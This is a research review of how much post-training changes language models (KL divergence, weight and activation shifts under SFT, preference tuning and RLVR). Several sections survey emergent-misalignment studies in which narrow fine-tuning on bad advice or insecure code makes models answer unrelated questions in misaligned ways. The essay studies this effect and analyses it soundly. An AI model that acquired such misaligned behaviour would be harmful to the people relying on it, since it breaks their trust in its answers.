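The new output layer recovered 25 to 62 per cent of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 67 to 94 per cent of its gain in truthfulness. In the Llama models, it also eliminated harmful answers to 100 dangerous requests, though a model that refused every request would get the same score.

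In a GSM8K problem about the total cost of several kinds of pastry, the base model added up the prices and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it calculated the cost of each item correctly, as the chat model did, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning also improves how a model reasons and uses its context. They found that the correction nearly eliminated the KL divergence over the first ten or so tokens of an answer, but not over later tokens.

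### Does the new definition answer the critics?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to the first criticism that different scores can require different amounts of information, so their version of the hypothesis allows performance to keep rising with more data. Their mathematics data, which take up about 76 bits per example, give the reply some support. At that rate, the 7,500 examples in the GSM8K experiment would take up about 70 kilobytes, though the original problems probably compress less well than their dataset, which contains many variations on the same problems. Thousands of examples can take people a lot of work to write and still contain little information compared with the terabytes of data used in pretraining.

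But the new definition changes the question. The original hypothesis was that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and program length doesn't measure where they come from. A short program can teach a model a hundred news events that it never saw in pretraining, because they fit into a few kilobytes. Answering two-step questions about them also requires a command of language, so the task would be complex without a model. Teaching the model these events could therefore count as superficial adaptation under the new definition, even though it adds the kind of knowledge that, under the original hypothesis, comes from pretraining.

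They reply to Chen and colleagues that the word "superficial" need not refer only to the output layer. They also tested the method on Olmo 3 7B and found that it produced programs that were neither short nor accurate. The length is unsurprising, because a change confined to one layer can still be large. The output matrix of Llama-2-7b, for example, has 131 million entries, which take up about 2.1 billion bits.

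A short program can also change the computation in every layer, as a prompt does when the model attends to it throughout an answer. The half-kilobyte program for Olmo 3 32B is therefore consistent with the finding that improving a model's mathematics takes more than changing how it chooses words at the end of its computation. Chen and colleagues studied which part of the model has to work differently, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues studied how long a program has to be to produce that change.

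### Upper bounds without a threshold

Conditional task complexity is uncomputable, so no general procedure can find the shortest program. The length of any program that reaches the target score is only an upper bound on the complexity. The apparent drop in complexity after post-training is therefore a difference between two upper bounds, and it could shrink considerably if someone found a shorter program for the pretrained model.

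How tight the bounds are depends on how well researchers search for short programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried combining training examples with a few adjustable parameters but found no better programs. They could not tell whether their existing programs were already close to the shortest possible or the combination was poorly designed. Reinforcement learning may find shorter ones. The 13-parameter adapter of Morris and colleagues takes up 208 bits, and they report that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning's performance. That comparison comes from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, but it suggests that bounds based on SFT adapters may be far too high.

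The complexity of a task without any model is even harder to estimate, because estimating it would require a program that solves the task from scratch. The researchers therefore can't measure how much information a model contains about a task, and they only assume that their tasks are complex without a model.

The choice of programming language also matters for short programs. Changing the language alters every length by at most a constant, but when a Python script accounts for most of a 4,358-bit program, that constant could be larger than everything the program adds to the model.

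They also decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial. The answer can depend entirely on the target score. Adapting Olmo 3 32B to score 70 per cent on GSM8K takes a program of half a kilobyte. Reaching 78 per cent takes about 150 kilobytes, and none of the programs they tried reached 90 per cent.

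## Whether a small measured change means a small change in behaviour

Many of the measurements so far find that tuning changes the model little by the measure used. Concluding that the model also learned little assumes that small changes have small consequences. Several studies let us check this assumption because they measure both the change and its consequences, such as lost abilities, new abilities, or different behaviour on questions unrelated to the training.

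### Predicting what a model forgets

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Scores on those benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved on the new task with GRPO, but fell substantially as it improved with SFT. When the model was trained on mathematics with SFT, even small gains were accompanied by sharp drops.

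The researchers used a toy task to find out which measure of change predicts forgetting, because they needed many more training runs than are practical with large models. They first trained a small image classifier to tell even digits from odd ones and to recognize items of clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains.

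| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, KL(original‖tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, KL(tuned‖original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between predictions | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between predictions | 0.56 |
| Weights, largest singular value of the difference | 0.58 |
| Weights, weighted by importance for the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
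| Activations, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |

Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence predicts forgetting best, although they computed it only on inputs from the new task. Changes in weights and activations have some predictive value, but some models changed a lot by these measures without forgetting, and others forgot after changing little. For language models, the researchers report an R² only for KL divergence (0.71), so the ranking of the measures is based on a three-layer network.

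There is no R² for update sparsity or matrix rank. When the team repeated the training in float32, the weight updates were no longer sparse, as expected if rounding caused the sparsity. The models performed identically, so sparsity can't explain their performance. All the training methods produced full-rank changes.

### Learning a task without moving far

A low KL divergence from the starting model suggests that a model has forgotten little, but the model may still have learned a lot. The GRPO models stayed closer to the starting model than SFT models that reached the same accuracy on the new task.

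Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.5. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio between the correct ones, their probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and KL(tuned‖original) is 1 bit. If training instead uses written examples that always give the second correct answer, that answer's probability becomes 1 and the divergence is 3.3 bits. Both tuned models always answer correctly. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the solution with the smallest such divergence.

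The experiments support the earlier explanation that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to the original because the model learns from its own answers. A simpler method that reinforced only the model's own correct answers gave results much like GRPO's, while a preference method trained on other models' answers gave results like those of SFT. SFT can also keep the model close to the original. In the toy task, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Part of the divergence after ordinary SFT may therefore come from arbitrary choices in the written answers rather than from how much the model learned.

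### Low-rank training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it with a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible. Their experiments test whether a very restricted update can have broad effects. They don't measure ordinary instruction tuning, because the training data are deliberately bad and most of the experiments start from an existing chat model.

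In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training it on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and a judge model scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply, both with a single rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

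A rank-1 adapter on one matrix of this model has roughly ten to twenty thousand adjustable numbers, about a millionth of the model's weights. But a low-rank change can still be large, and Rao and colleagues multiplied the rank-1 adapter's learned change by a scaling factor of 256.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three kinds of bad advice. They then looked for the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the misalignment. In each fine-tuned model, they replaced the contributions of five heads with those from the original model.

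| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% |

Replacing randomly chosen heads from the same layers had less effect, so a few components carry much of the behaviour.

The behaviour is also sensitive to details of the data. Rao and colleagues trained a misaligned model on 40 examples of good advice, which seemed to correct it, and it stayed well behaved even when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They also tracked the direction in which the adapter's weights moved. This direction changed abruptly during the first round of bad advice but not in later rounds, so an abrupt change was not a reliable sign of misalignment.

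### A larger change with a smaller effect

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared adapters of several ranks with full fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4 per cent at rank 1, 7.4 at rank 8, 5.1 at rank 32 and 1.3 at rank 64. After full fine-tuning on the same data, it was about 0.3 per cent.

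Full fine-tuning nevertheless shifted the model's average activations about 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 adapter did. The difference in behaviour corresponded to the direction of the shift. The researchers computed a misalignment direction from misaligned and aligned answers, much as Du and colleagues computed a truth direction. The shift's cosine similarity with the misalignment direction was 0.17 for the rank-1 adapter and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Even for the rank-1 adapter, only about 3 per cent of the shift's squared length lay along this direction, so a measurement of the total shift would mostly have reflected movement in other directions.

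The result depends on the model, the data and the training method together, so it doesn't mean that full fine-tuning is safe or that low rank causes misalignment. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with 1 per cent for good medical advice. With insecure code, versions of the model with 7 and 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers at most about 2 per cent of the time at every rank.

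A model can also become misaligned without moving in the misalignment direction. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed the model away from that direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned responses rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent. Pushing the model in random directions did not raise the share.

### Several measurements on the same checkpoints

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured both predictions and activations. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, using either SFT on a larger Qwen model's answers or GRPO with a reward for correct answers. To compare activations, they projected those from each layer onto their two main directions of variation, averaged the results over texts and layers, and measured how far this average moved.

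In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders trained on the base model to compare which latents are active together. For each model, they multiplied the strengths of latents at one layer by those at a later layer, averaged the products over 500 texts, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. The distance between two models is the share of all listed pairs that appear in only one of the two lists. If the lists have 9,700 pairs in common, the distance is 600/10,300, or 0.058.

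The table lists these results alongside figures from earlier sections. "Unmeasured" means that the study in that row did not test the stage on its own.

| Measurement and source | SFT | Preference tuning | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on mathematics, Qwen3-14B (Huan and colleagues) | 0.372 | unmeasured | 0.084 |
| Average change in token rank, Qwen3-14B (Huan and colleagues) | 10.6 | unmeasured | 0.98 |
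| Shifted tokens (Zhang and colleagues, *The Imitation Game*) | 5.5% | unmeasured | 0.2% |
| Unchanged weights (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 6–15% | 81.4% (Tülu 3 8B) | 86.0% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| Activation shift on mathematics, Qwen3-14B (Huan and colleagues) | 21.4 | unmeasured | 8.5 |
| Distance between latent pairs, Tülu 3 8B (Chen and colleagues) | 0.331 | 0.204 | 0.042 |
| Distance between latent pairs, Qwen3-1.7B (Chen and colleagues) | 0.057–0.062 | 0.032–0.036 | 0.034–0.039 |
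| Latents specific to the tuned model (Minder and colleagues) | 134, including later chat tuning (Gemma 2 2B) | unmeasured | 0 (Qwen 1.5B, further RL) |

In every row that separates SFT from RLVR, SFT changed the model more. Because this holds across tokens, weights and activations, it is unlikely to come from a flaw in one method. It also fits *Sparse but Critical*, where SFT promoted more tokens from outside the base model's top three than reinforcement learning did. Preference tuning resembles reinforcement learning in the share of weights it leaves unchanged, but in Tülu 3 it changed the latent pairs almost five times as much as RLVR did.

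Some of the distances are no larger than chance variation between training runs. When Chen and colleagues repeated the SFT run on Qwen3-1.7B with different random seeds, the models were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, more than half their distance from the starting model. The distances for DPO and GRPO were about the same as those between repeated runs. Comparing a base model with a single tuned model can't show how much of the difference a second run would reproduce.

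The stages rank differently by measured change than by improvement. Huan and colleagues trained two SFT models, one on direct answers and one on answers with long reasoning. Each score is an average over four tests, in per cent. The general tests include following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

| Qwen3-14B version | Activation shift, mathematics | Score, mathematics | Activation shift, general tests | Score, general tests |
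|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 27.7 | – | 45.7 |
| SFT on direct answers | 21.4 | 32.3 | 113.7 | 29.0 |
| SFT on long reasoning | 19.2 | 49.8 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| RLVR | 8.5 | 53.8 | 36.9 | 53.2 |

In mathematics, the model whose activations moved least improved the most. On the general tests, the activations of the RLVR model and the model trained on long reasoning moved by nearly the same amount, but the RLVR model gained 7.5 points and the other lost 24.6. Huan and colleagues interpret the smaller shifts under RLVR as a sign that it preserves general abilities, but in their figures the size of the shift does not predict the score.

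Some of the drop in scores after SFT may come from answers in the wrong format. The model trained on long reasoning scored 2.3 per cent on a test of recognizing invented facts, so low that it probably often failed to answer in the expected form. That would still be a serious change for a user. The measure of activations is also crude, because averaging hides shifts that cancel out.

Similarly, RLVR in Tülu 3 changed the latent pairs by 0.042, less than the 0.097 between two RLVR versions made from the same DPO model. Yet Lambert and colleagues found that this stage added about three points in school mathematics. In Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO clearly improved accuracy at calling software functions, although the trained model's distance from the starting model was within the range of repeated runs. SFT moved the model further, but its gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero on 100 test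 items. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from this contrast, because they measured accuracy on function-calling tasks and distance on general text.

The researchers also tested whether the latents in the changed pairs matter for the model's output. Disturbing those specific to the SFT model had on average 12 times the effect of disturbing random ones. But the experiment did not show that SFT had made the model depend on them in a new way, so they claim only a change in structure, not in mechanism.

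### Was the behaviour already there?

If a very restricted update has broad effects, the base model may already have been capable of the behaviour, and training may only have made it more likely. That would support the superficial alignment hypothesis. Alternatively, the size and rank of an update may be poor guides to its importance, whether the behaviour is old or new. In that case, a small measured change isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis.

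Some evidence supports the first reading. Drake and Eberstadt found that the misalignment direction already separated misaligned from aligned answers in the base model, with an AUC of about 0.89. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen misaligned answer scores higher than a randomly chosen aligned one; guessing gives 0.5.) But a model trained on novels needs to represent villains to predict what they say, so it can have such a direction without any tendency to behave like a villain.

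In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could partly predict where misalignment would appear. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each test prompt was from the training prompts in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get worse answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The original model's representations therefore help determine how far the effect spreads, but this would also be true if training had created the behaviour.

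The same study gives reasons to doubt that every such update activates the same stored disposition. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its answers worse. When Li and colleagues changed only the format, rewriting advice as code or code as advice, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5 per cent on average.

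The evidence for the second reading is more direct. Full fine-tuning on insecure code moved the activations further than a rank-1 adapter did but caused far less misalignment. RLVR moved them less than SFT did but improved mathematics more. These comparisons hold whatever the base model contained. Both readings can be true, since behaviours already present in the base model may be the kind that a small update can bring out.

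To separate them, researchers would need to control the base model's training data. They could train two small models from scratch on the same text, but add stories about an invented character with a set of arbitrary habits to one model's data. They would then fine-tune both models on examples of all those habits until both showed the habits equally often, and compare the resulting changes in predictions, weights and activations. Several runs with different seeds would show how much the measurements vary by chance.

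If the model that had never read about the character needed a much larger change than the model that had, a small change would be evidence that a behaviour was already there. If both needed about the same change, we could not use its size to judge whether a behaviour was there before tuning. The studies of emergent misalignment can't make this comparison, because they start from released models whose pretraining the researchers did not control.
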